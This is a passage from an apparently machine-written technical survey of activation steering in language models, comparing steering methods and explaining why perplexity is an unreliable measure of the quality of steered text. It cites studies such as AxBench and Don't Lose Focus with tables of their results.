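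On ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark, a judge model rated concept presence, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues combined the three ratings in a harmonic mean, which a single low rating pulls down. For Gemma, the difference of means scored 1.06 and SPLIT scored 1.65. Most of this gain comes from training the vector rather than from SPLIT in particular, since RePS, an earlier training method, scored 1.56. For Qwen, the difference of means scored 1.00, RePS 1.64 and SPLIT 1.65. When Xu and colleagues trained weight changes or LoRA on Gemma instead of a vector, RePS scored slightly higher than SPLIT.

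The test has only eight requests per concept, so gaps of 0.01 are not meaningful. Concept presence is part of the combined score and rose with it, from 1.16 with the difference of means to 1.85 with SPLIT for Gemma. Training clearly gives more control without ruining the text. It is unclear from these scores whether SPLIT preserves fluency better than RePS at equal control.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, blame a more specific fault: steering makes the model look at the wrong parts of the prompt. An attention head computes a query vector $q$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for each token it can draw on. The dot products of query and keys, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ for vectors of $d$ numbers, go through a softmax to give the attention weights. Query steering adds $\lambda r$ to $q$, where $r$ is a steering vector for that head. This changes the difference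 between the scores of tokens $j$ and $j'$ by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\; r\cdot(k_j-k_{j'})$$

So the vector moves attention between two tokens unless it is orthogonal to the difference between their keys.

On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest of the context, more so at higher strengths. On one maths problem, a steered model wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of the pizza, although it did.

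Query steering works only by changing attention scores, so they can't all be kept unchanged. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. The SKOP method instead uses a sample of ordinary tasks to find the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens, and removes only these directions from the steering vector. Attention can then still shift among the focus tokens. SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the focus most and uses the original vectors elsewhere.

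The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A judge rated corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction, from 1 to 4. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the last column averages the GSM8K score with scores on tests of instruction following, science and common sense.

| Method | Corrigibility | Truthfulness | GSM8K | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.94 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 59.6 |
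| CAA (residual stream) | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 22.5 | 26.6 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 55.5 |

SKOP cuts the average loss of ability from 33 points to 4 and leaves control almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues report that, overall, it reduces the loss five to seven times and keeps over 95% of the steering effect. This is the clearest improvement of the three methods, and it held up on longer texts. At 16,000 tokens, the model found a hidden fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering, and 88.2% with SKOP.

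These tests measure whether answers are correct, not how well the text reads. SKOP also applies only to query steering. A vector added to the residual stream changes the queries, the keys, the information that attention passes on, and the output of the feed-forward blocks, so there is no single term to correct. Changes in where the model attends may well explain some of CAA's poor results in the table, but Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream steering to future work.

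In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer the residual stream only at tokens whose activations fall on the unwanted side of a linear classifier's boundary. They train the classifier to separate activations from wanted and unwanted responses, and use its direction as the steering vector. Comparing a token's projection $\rho$ onto this direction with the boundary $m$ shows which side the token is on. They propose two methods for changing the projection. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves it to a fixed target, the average for wanted responses plus $\alpha$ standard deviations. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds $2\alpha(m-\rho)$, which at $\alpha=1$ reflects the token across the boundary.

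Suppose the boundary is at 0, wanted responses have an average projection of 2, and three tokens have projections of −3, −0.5 and 2. A fixed vector of length 4 moves them to 1, 3.5 and 6, so the token that was already at the wanted average ends up furthest from the boundary. The target method with $\alpha=0$ moves all three to 2. The mirror method with $\alpha=1$ gives 3, 0.5 and 2.

To test this, the researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to be dismissive or dishonest and steered it back towards compassion or honesty. For each method, they chose the layer and strength with the best trait score among those that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. A judge model gave all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

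| Condition | Compassion | Coherence | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, unsteered | 81 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Bad instructions, unsteered | 25 | 88 | 24 | 94 |
| Fixed vector | 78 | 87 | 75 | 89 |
| Target method | 75 | 91 | 77 | 87 |
| Mirror method | 71 | 95 | 62 | 89 |

For compassion, methods with higher trait scores were less coherent. A weaker fixed vector might have done as well as the mirror method, so these figures don't show that the mirror method offers a better trade-off between trait score and coherence. For honesty, the mirror method scored 13 points lower than the fixed vector and was no more coherent. Steering only the model's own words and not the prompt had a similar effect. The fixed vector then reached an honesty score of only 38, with a coherence of 91.

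Selective steering has a clearer advantage on other measures. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three general ability tests at the settings in the table, and the mirror method preserved them best. The target method did almost as well, except that it reduced Llama's ability when steering for honesty. In that case, the activations of neutral prompts lay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the method kept changing the activations of tokens unrelated to honesty. In longer conversations, the fixed vector produced the most repetition and the mirror method the least. At high strengths, the fixed compassion vector also lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

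*A Coin Flip Per Token* uses a related safeguard that clamps each token's projection onto the steering vector to a set range after steering. Adding the clamp improved fluency with all other settings unchanged. The paper's explanation is that the clamp keeps activations in their natural range without weakening the steering. But the clamp has an effect only when it reduces the steering, so some of the gain may again come from steering less.

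## Measuring text quality with perplexity and other scores

Researchers need a measure of text quality to compare how well different methods steer at the same quality. Most report perplexity, but they use the word for three different measurements, which can give conflicting results for the same steered model.

### Three measurements called perplexity

| Model that computes the probabilities | Text it scores | Example |
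|---|---|---|
| The steered model | Existing text | Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a million tokens of web text |
| An outside model | Text by the steered model | Liu and colleagues use GPT-2 XL to score GPT-2 Large |
| The unsteered model | Text by the steered model | Herbster and colleagues use the original model to score steered answers |

If texts come from a distribution $q$ and a model with distribution $p$ scores them, the expected cross-entropy has two parts:

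$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the texts, which is low when they vary little.

When the steered model scores existing text, $q$ stays the same, so any change in perplexity comes from the model. A large rise is good evidence of damage, but a small one may only reflect the intended change in preference. This measurement also misses faults that appear only when the model continues its own output. For example, a model can predict the next word of a newspaper article quite well and still get stuck repeating itself when it generates text.

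Perplexity under an outside model is computed on the steered model's output, so it can detect jumbled words. But that output is sampled from the steered model's own distribution $q$, and steering can lower the entropy of $q$. If the output becomes repetitive, perplexity can fall while the text gets worse.

Using the unsteered model as the scorer has the same problem and a second one. Steering is meant to produce text that the unsteered model would rarely write, so successful steering raises perplexity. Herbster and colleagues reduce this effect by instructing the scorer to show the wanted trait, such as honesty. They then compare the steered answer with the one the unsteered model writes under those instructions.

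This comparison can still mislead when the steered text has low entropy. Suppose the unsteered model gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at every step. Text sampled from it has an expected cross-entropy of 1.04 nats, or a perplexity of 2.83. If a steered model always picks the first word, its text has a perplexity of 2 under the unsteered model, so this monotonous text appears more natural than the unsteered model's own samples.

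### Why steering can improve predictions of wedding text

Turner and colleagues used the first of these measurements on GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. At layer 16, they added the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, with a coefficient of 1, and compared the model's perplexity with and without this steering. For comparison, they also ran the unsteered model with "weddings" placed before each sentence.

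| Perplexity relative to the unmodified model | Wedding-related sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" as a prompt | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector lowered perplexity on wedding-related sentences by 12.5%. It made "bride" about five times as probable on average. The largest decreases in probability were about 30%, for words with no obvious common theme. The prompt lowered perplexity almost as much on wedding text but raised it much more on other text. Turner and colleagues counted only predictions at positions they had not directly modified, so the figures exclude any damage at the modified positions.

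This is consistent with the theorem that steering raises average cross-entropy. For a perfectly trained model, the expected increase after any given context is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha)$, where $p$ and $p_\alpha$ are the next-word distributions before and after steering, and this can't be negative. This expectation weights each possible next word by how often it follows the context. Selecting documents because they contain wedding words changes those weights, so steering can lower cross-entropy on those documents.

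Suppose the model correctly gives "bride" a probability of 0.02 at some point, and steering raises it to 0.10. The other words' probabilities shrink in proportion. Over all sentences with the same beginning, cross-entropy changes by

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.90}=+0.051$$

If "bride" comes next in 10% of the selected sentences, the change for those sentences is

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10}+0.90\ln\frac{0.98}{0.90}=-0.084$$

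Perplexity therefore rises by 5% over all the sentences and falls by 8% over the selected ones. The model also scored the sentences without the rest of their documents, so its input often didn't show that the subject was weddings. Both the vector and the prompt supplied that information.

The theorem doesn't allow for the 0.6% improvement on unrelated sentences. But it assumes perfect training and averages over the training data, whereas GPT-2 XL is imperfect and learned from longer documents, not isolated sentences. The improvement is small enough that either difference could explain it.

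### Scoring the model's old answers

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, used a different kind of existing text, the unsteered model's answers to questions. They measured the probability the steered model assigned to those answers. They chose this text because they were steering the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which is meant to answer questions rather than continue web pages. Their vectors targeted traits such as honesty, extraversion and political bias.

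At a strength of 1, perplexity worsened on almost all topics. Hao and colleagues also used questions that DeepSeek R1, another language model, had written to bring out differences between the steered and unsteered models, and detected no improvement on them. They conclude that steering vectors harm the model's performance.

The choice of text makes this result almost inevitable. If the answers are sampled from the unsteered model, the expected rise in cross-entropy is exactly the KL divergence from the unsteered model to the steered one. Any change in the distribution makes this divergence positive, even one that improves every answer. Hao and colleagues note that their measure approximates this divergence. The measure shows how much steering changes the answers, but not whether they got worse.

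Their MMLU results for the same model are less negative. At a strength of 2, vectors made from a single pair of examples lowered its score by 31%, but vectors made from five or more pairs raised it by 2 to 4%.

Comparing losses across existing texts can show which kinds of text a steering vector makes more likely, even when the average loss is hard to interpret. When Gemma 2 2B was steered with a French-language feature and tested on a random set of texts, the loss fell most on a French text and rose most on a Dutch one.

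### Predictable text can be bad text

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the perplexity an outside model assigns to text tracks the text's fluency. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen 3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The target concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each, such as carrots and golf, for a total of 60.

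For each concept, the study compared the unmodified models with prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering: CAA, ITI and Linear AcT. Every combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, from generic prompts such as "Tell a story". The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 computed the perplexity of the continuations. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B judged each continuation from 0 to 2 on concept presence, fluency and relevance to the prompt.

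The researchers also rated 1,200 of the continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. On fluency, their rating matched the judge's in 1,004 of the 1,188 cases they report, and differed by two points in only 15. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for concept presence, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for relevance to the prompt.

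They then averaged the scores for each of the 48 combinations of model and method and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The correlation was 0 between perplexity and fluency, and 0.81 between fluency and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

Five of their examples show how the two measures diverge. The ratios below ignore capitalization but count "carrot" and "carrots" as different words.

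| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A factual sentence about London | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a story about a young rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

Text that gets stuck in a loop is bad but has very low perplexity, because after a few repetitions the scoring model gives the next one a high probability. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is $1/0.9$, or 1.11. Even a loop that starts later in the text can give a bad text a low perplexity. If the first 20 tokens of a continuation have a probability of 0.05 each, their perplexity is 20, but if the next 80 are a loop with probabilities of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.98.

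The harmless question about the carrot has the highest perplexity because it is short and uses the word in an unusual place. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Macocco and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models often wrote ornate, original sentences that were fluent but had high perplexity.

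*Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives by people with rewrites by language models. Under GPT-2, the originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4 and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewrites were more predictable to GPT-2, but that alone doesn't make them better writing.

This explains why adding a fixed bias to listed words improved perplexity in Yang and Klein's topic experiment, although people rated the text much less fluent. It is also a reason not to treat SWAI's low perplexity on reading level as evidence of good prose, especially since simple text is easy to predict.

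Perplexity may still be useful in some cases, because the correlation of 0 depends on the mix of texts. Loops lower perplexity and jumbled words raise it, so bad texts can lie at both ends of the scale. The 48 averages also combine base models with instruction-tuned ones, whose replies were generally fluent but shorter and more varied, which raises perplexity. Within one model and one method, where the main fault is jumbled text, the correlation could be much stronger.

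### Confidence and averaging

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) identifies faults in perplexity that don't depend on repetition. It concerns how well a model solves a task, so it is most relevant to the steered model's perplexity on existing text.

They prove a result about a transformer that must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose it can copy every prefix of some infinitely long string correctly, with high confidence. By an earlier theorem, for common types of position encoding, changing one symbol in a long enough input barely changes the model's predictions. So if someone flips one bit in a long enough prefix, the model still writes the original string and gets that bit wrong. The error adds a limited amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average loss shrinks as the string gets longer.

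Perplexity can be low even when a model's answer is wrong. If a model gives every correct bit in a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is 1.010. If it instead gives one correct bit a probability of 0.01, its answer is wrong, but its perplexity rises only to 1.015. As the string gets longer and the model more certain, log-perplexity can approach zero even though the answer is still wrong. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend when they asked Gemma 3 4B to copy long strings of zeros that ended in a one, although the results were noisy.

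Perplexity also depends on confidence as well as accuracy. In their simplest example, a model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice a probability of $1-\gamma$. If it is right with frequency $a$, its log-perplexity is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its choices a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 90% of the time but gives its choices a probability of 0.999 has a perplexity of 2.00. The second model is more accurate but has the worse perplexity, because when it is wrong, it has given the correct answer a very low probability.

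To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved it every 100 training steps and compared the versions. On strings no longer than those in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so versions with lower perplexity were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so versions with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

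Steering can cause a similar problem. A large steering vector can change the model's confidence as well as its answers, so perplexity can change by much more or less than accuracy does.

### What the alternatives miss

**Type-token ratio.** This ratio is easy to compute and detects repetition, which perplexity scores favourably. That is probably why it did so well in the experiment by Macocco and colleagues, where steered models often repeated the target word. However, a random list of different words gets a perfect score of 1. The ratio also tends to fall in longer texts, because words such as "the" and "of" recur, so comparisons are only fair between texts of similar length. Successful steering can lower the score too, since simple English for young readers should use fewer different words. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for better steering methods,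 whose faults may be subtler.

**Similarity between outputs.** A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the average cosine similarity between the vectors measures how alike the outputs are. High similarity can mean that the model keeps writing nearly the same thing, but similarity also rises when steering works, because a thousand good texts about carrots resemble each other more than a thousand texts on any topic. In the experiment, similarity predicted concept presence very well, so it is hard to use as a separate measure of quality.

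Comparing the texts with the name of the concept instead gives a measure of success that takes little compute. It correlated at 0.97 with the judge's concept score. But the carrot loop had a similarity of 0.60 and the sensible text about vitamin A only 0.54, so this measure also needs a separate check on quality.

**Judge models.** A judge model can score grammar, sense and repetition together, and its fluency ratings agreed fairly well with people's. But its scale may be too coarse. In the same experiment, 72% of continuations got the top score for relevance to the prompt, which makes it hard to tell good methods apart. The judge also gave full marks in 176 cases where people gave only one point. In most of these, the continuation defined a word in the prompt instead of doing what the prompt asked.

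The details of the judge's instructions also affect how closely its ratings match people's. Macocco and colleagues got better agreement when the judge gave its score before its explanation, which also reduced the tokens needed per rating from about 150 to 10. Hao and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge behaviour and coherence but did not check its ratings against people's.

A judge that rates only the target concept can be badly misleading. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, using a difference of means. When the strength rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, but the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction following fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the text no longer made sense and this mean was 0.04, but the concept score was still rising.

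Task benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K test whether a steered model can still answer questions. They can reveal damage that a short, fluent sample would hide. But MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't test writing, so a model could keep its score and still write repetitive text.

Small benchmark samples make scores less reliable. Soo and colleagues used five questions per subject from MMLU and ten from MMLU-Pro, a harder version. For three of their four methods, weak steering slightly raised the MMLU-Pro score. The researchers suggest that the vectors acted as helpful noise, but with so few questions the rise could also be due to chance.

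**Combined scores.** Some papers merge success and quality into one number. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) introduced the perplexity-normalised effect, which *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) uses to find a stable range of strengths for each model:

$$\frac{\text{effect}(\alpha)-\text{effect}(0)}{\text{PPL}(\alpha)/\text{PPL}(0)}$$

Suppose a score divides the increase in the steering effect by the factor by which perplexity changes. If steering raises the effect by 0.6 and doubles perplexity, the score is 0.3. If the output is a repetitive loop that raises the effect by 0.9 and halves perplexity under an outside model, the score is 1.8, because both the larger effect and the lower perplexity increase it. Measuring perplexity on existing text largely avoids this problem because the loop itself is not scored.

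Soo and colleagues multiply a judge's ratings for behaviour and coherence. This avoids the problem with perplexity but hides the trade-off between behaviour and coherence. A text rated 0.9 for behaviour and 0.4 for coherence gets the same score as one rated 0.4 for behaviour and 0.9 for coherence, although the first is nearly incoherent and the second is barely steered.

### Where perplexity is still useful

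Perplexity on a fixed set of human texts is a good way to find serious damage. A model can't improve its score by generating repetitive text, and the measurement requires no judge or random sampling. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used this measure to compare directions for suppressing fabricated answers. The unsteered model had a perplexity of 4.81 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

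| Source of the direction | Strength −0.5 | Strength −1 | Strength −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Tokens of the response | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |

Random vectors left perplexity near 4.81, so the damage came from these particular directions, not just from adding any vector to the activations. The directions from response tokens also steered less effectively, so a perplexity of 276 is enough reason to reject them.

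Perplexity can also narrow the search for a good steering strength. When Soo and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, perplexity on 100 web documents began to rise clearly at a strength of about 40 for all four methods. Scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro stayed close to normal at strengths below 50 and dropped sharply between 50 and 150. Measuring perplexity on so few documents takes little compute, and it pointed to roughly the same limit as the benchmarks.

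Perplexity measured by an outside model is also useful, if high and low values are interpreted differently. A very high value, such as the 6,000 in Ahmed's experiment with scientific abstracts, strongly suggests that something has gone wrong. A low value can result from repetition, so the text should also be checked for that. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers the tense and aspect of verbs, reports both the change in perplexity and the rate of degenerate outputs.

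When steering is mild, perplexity and judge ratings can both show a small loss in quality. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering raised mean perplexity by only 0.2 to 0.3, and GPT-4o's average fluency rating fell from 4.16 to about 4.0 out of 5. Neither measure would be enough to rank two methods that differ by so little.

### Comparing methods at equal quality

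Turner and colleagues asked models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table gives their results for turning positive reviews negative, with perplexity computed by a separate model.

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 17.5% | 8.95 |
| ActAdd on OPT | 43.2% | 24.2 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 |
| PREADD on OPT | 63.1% | 68.4 |

PREADD succeeds more often than ActAdd, but its text has nearly three times the perplexity. A stronger ActAdd vector might match PREADD's success rate, or a weaker PREADD setting might produce better text. FUDGE looks better than ActAdd because it succeeds more often at almost the same perplexity.

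Even this comparison is doubtful, because the conditions differed. For ActAdd, Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 30% of the probability. The results they took from other papers came from sampling the full distribution, which by itself tends to raise perplexity. They also scored text with a newer model than the one used in the PREADD study. Perplexities from different models are hard to compare because the models differ in architecture and training data as well as tokenisation (*Ask a Local*, 2025).

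A fair test uses the same prompts, sampling settings, text lengths and scoring model for every method, and tries each method at a range of strengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tested three small models on 150 concepts and 50 prompts. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, but the useful range varied widely between concepts, prompts and methods. A single strength could work well for one method and badly for another, even if both perform equally well at their best settings.

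The next step is to plot success against quality at every intervention strength. Suppose method A reaches 60% success at a quality of 80 out of 100, and 80% at a quality of 50. Method B reaches 55% at a quality of 88, and 70% at 82. A looks better if each paper reports only its highest success rate (80% against 70%), but B is better if the text must have a quality of at least 80 (70% against 60%). A method's Pareto frontier is the set of points that none of its other settings beats on both measures. One method is clearly better only if its frontier lies above the other's at the qualities that matter.

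*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies such a threshold to personality traits and emotions. It keeps only the strengths at which a judge rates both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85 out of 100, then reports the largest effect among them. It also repeats the comparison with other thresholds. Some methods scored about the same at every threshold because they steered so weakly that their text always passed.

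*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) excludes methods whose average fluency is below 4 out of 5 and compares the rest over the widest range each can cover without losing text quality. At high enough strengths, adding vectors could make the text express a trait more strongly than prompting did, but the text got clearly worse. Comparing only the maximum effects would have favoured the vectors.

*Steerable by Design* trains a 3-billion-weight model from the start to respond to a steering signal. Raising the signal's strength from 3 to 6 increased the concept score from 0.37 to 1.31, while the combined score for fluency and instruction following fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. Steering Pythia with the difference of means gave a concept score of 0.50 and a combined score of 1.01. At strength 6, the new method therefore has more than twice the concept score and a higher combined score, though some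 of the gap may come from the different underlying models.

When a method is tested at many strengths, its highest score is likely to be partly luck, because scores vary by chance. This favors methods tested at more settings. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing each method's strength on one set of prompts and measuring success and quality on another.

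## How well sentiment, topic and other properties can be steered

Steering towards positive sentiment is fairly easy when a text could turn out positive or negative, but harder when it is already negative, like the first half of an unfavourable film review. About a third of DExperts' continuations of negative prompts were positive. The film-review experiment by Turner and colleagues, discussed above for positive reviews, also included negative ones.

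### Turning negative reviews positive

Turner and colleagues tested OPT, an older base model with 6.7 billion weights, and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 reviews from the film website IMDb. They used a classifier to determine whether the sentiment had changed and OpenAI's davinci-002 to compute perplexity. They measured relevance as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the review and its continuation. The table gives the results for negative reviews.

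| Method | Became positive | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 44.5% | 9.4 | 0.42 |
| Prompting OPT | 36.5% | 50.9 | 0.29 |
| ActAdd on OPT | 56.4% | 21.0 | 0.36 |
| FUDGE | 55.1% | 22.7 | 0.32 |
| PREADD on OPT | 62.4% | 67.1 | 0.26 |
| Unsteered Llama 3 | 41.7% | 6.1 | 0.43 |
| ActAdd on Llama 3 | 66.9% | 15.2 | 0.28 |

In the negative-to-positive test, more than 40% of the continuations turned positive without steering, so ActAdd added only 12 percentage points on OPT and 25 on Llama 3. From positive to negative, the gain was larger on OPT (26 points) than on Llama 3 (13 points). Turner and colleagues call their negative-to-positive result the best so far, but they compare ActAdd on Llama 3 with a method that ran on OPT. On OPT, PREADD succeeded more often than ActAdd. The relevance of Llama 3's continuations also fell from 0.43 to 0.28, so some of the gain may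 come from text that strayed from the film.

Like the comparison for positive reviews, this one did not hold text quality equal. The steered rows have perplexities from 15 to 67. The sampling settings also differed, which may explain the high perplexity in the prompting row. FUDGE is the closest in perplexity to ActAdd on OPT, and these two methods are practically tied.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods over their whole range of strengths, but none of them acts on the logits. It is therefore still unknown whether logit or activation steering is better at reversing sentiment for a given quality of text.

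ActAdd's results on topic were uneven. At its best layer, the wedding vector nearly always produced a wedding-related word. Turner and colleagues also made vectors from single words for a range of other topics and had GPT-3.5 judge 100 completions for each. The steered model discussed the topic only 5 to 20% more often, and there was no such gain for art. The two tests used different measures, and it is easier to produce one wedding-related word than a text about weddings.

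### Summaries that have to stay true

Summaries are a better test than film reviews of how much steering degrades text, because a summary has to match its source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in sentiment, topic, toxicity or readability. For comparison, they wrote prompts that asked for more or less of the same property.

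The table gives average scores for a Llama model with 1 billion weights on news articles. The numbers at the top are steering strengths. For reading difficulty, the positive direction is towards simpler text.

| Property | −2 | −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
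| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

Steering at a strength of 1 has about as much effect as prompting. A strength of 2 has a much larger effect on sentiment and topic. The standard deviation of sentiment across summaries fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and nearly all of them came out strongly positive, which is a little worrying because some of the news stories must have been bad news. For reading difficulty, a strength of 2 worked less well than 1, and the scores became much more scattered. Prompting was better than steering at making the text harder to read.

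Braun and colleagues found that quality fell in two stages as steering strength increased. First the model invented facts to suit the target, such as good news that wasn't in the article. Steering for sentiment caused more of this than steering for readability. At higher strengths the model repeated words associated with the target. On Llama 8B, the overlap with human-written summaries stayed stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and all the models got substantially worse beyond 2. The sentiment score of 0.79 was therefore reached at the edge of the usable range.

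Steering hardly changed toxicity. Negative steering had little to remove, since summaries of these sources are rarely toxic, and positive steering had no effect until it was strong enough to ruin the text. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Steering one property mostly had small side effects on others, but these effects were not always mutual. In Qwen 32B, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative in sentiment, but steering sentiment did not affect toxicity.

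Steering worked better than prompting mainly in small models, and the two were about equal in larger ones. Prompting barely affected quality at either size.

Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At a given strength, the combination also did more damage in a test of topic steering on a small Qwen model. But it needs only a third of the strength for the same effect on sentiment, so the claim that it offers the best trade-off seems right for moderate strengths. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving out the vector at tokens that were already well on the target's side. This reduced both damage and control, much as selective steering did for compassion in Herbster and colleagues' study.

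### Adding a concept and keeping one out

All of these targets were properties to add. Macocco and colleagues tested both directions and got opposite rankings.

The study compared three steering methods with prompts like "You are an expert of carrots" and with LoRA fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept, testing how well each could inject one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. Prompting and fine-tuning scored higher than steering on both concept presence and fluency. Of the three steering methods, CAA had the best balance. When steering did get the concept into the text, the model often repeated it and ignored the request. Steering barely worked on instruction-tuned models (discussed in a later section).

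The removal experiment targeted toxicity, using test prompts written to provoke toxic answers. The steering methods learned from 356 toxic and 379 harmless texts, and the fine-tuned models learned from 455 toxic prompts with harmless continuations. In this experiment, all three steering methods beat both prompting and fine-tuning, often by a clear margin.

One plausible reason is that a prompt designed to provoke the opposite can counteract an instruction to be nice, whereas a vector changes the activations regardless of the prompt. Turner and colleagues' toxicity results also favor steering over prompting, though they too mix sampling settings. ActAdd lowered OPT's average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112, whereas prompting gave 0.200. On Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with, ActAdd lowered it only from 0.114 to 0.108.

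I would be careful about generalising from toxicity to removal as such.

 

Toxicity is the only target that Macocco and colleagues tried to remove, and a broken text counts as a success if it isn't toxic. They couldn't fully check whether the steered answers still addressed the prompt, because the judge model's safety training often kept it from giving a score. They also used only simple prompts, and a prompt tuned against these provocations might do better.

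### AxBench

The injection result agrees with the largest comparison of steering methods at the time, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder features and steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards each one. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction unrelated to the concept and work the concept into its answer. The score, which Xu and colleagues also used, is the harmonic mean of ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero scores 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

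Prompting scored 0.89, averaged over both models and two layers in each. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, on the smaller model only, and LoRA averaged 0.62. The best steering vector, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained on examples of each concept, averaged 0.54. The difference of means averaged 0.24 and single autoencoder features 0.17.

Steering with a linear classifier's weights scored only 0.10, although the classifier was among the best methods at detecting the same concepts in text. Li and colleagues had found a similar result for truthfulness.

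Newer methods have changed the top of the ranking. PrOSV, from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trains a vector's strength together with its direction and adds the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The table compares PrOSV with earlier results for one layer of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
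| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | |
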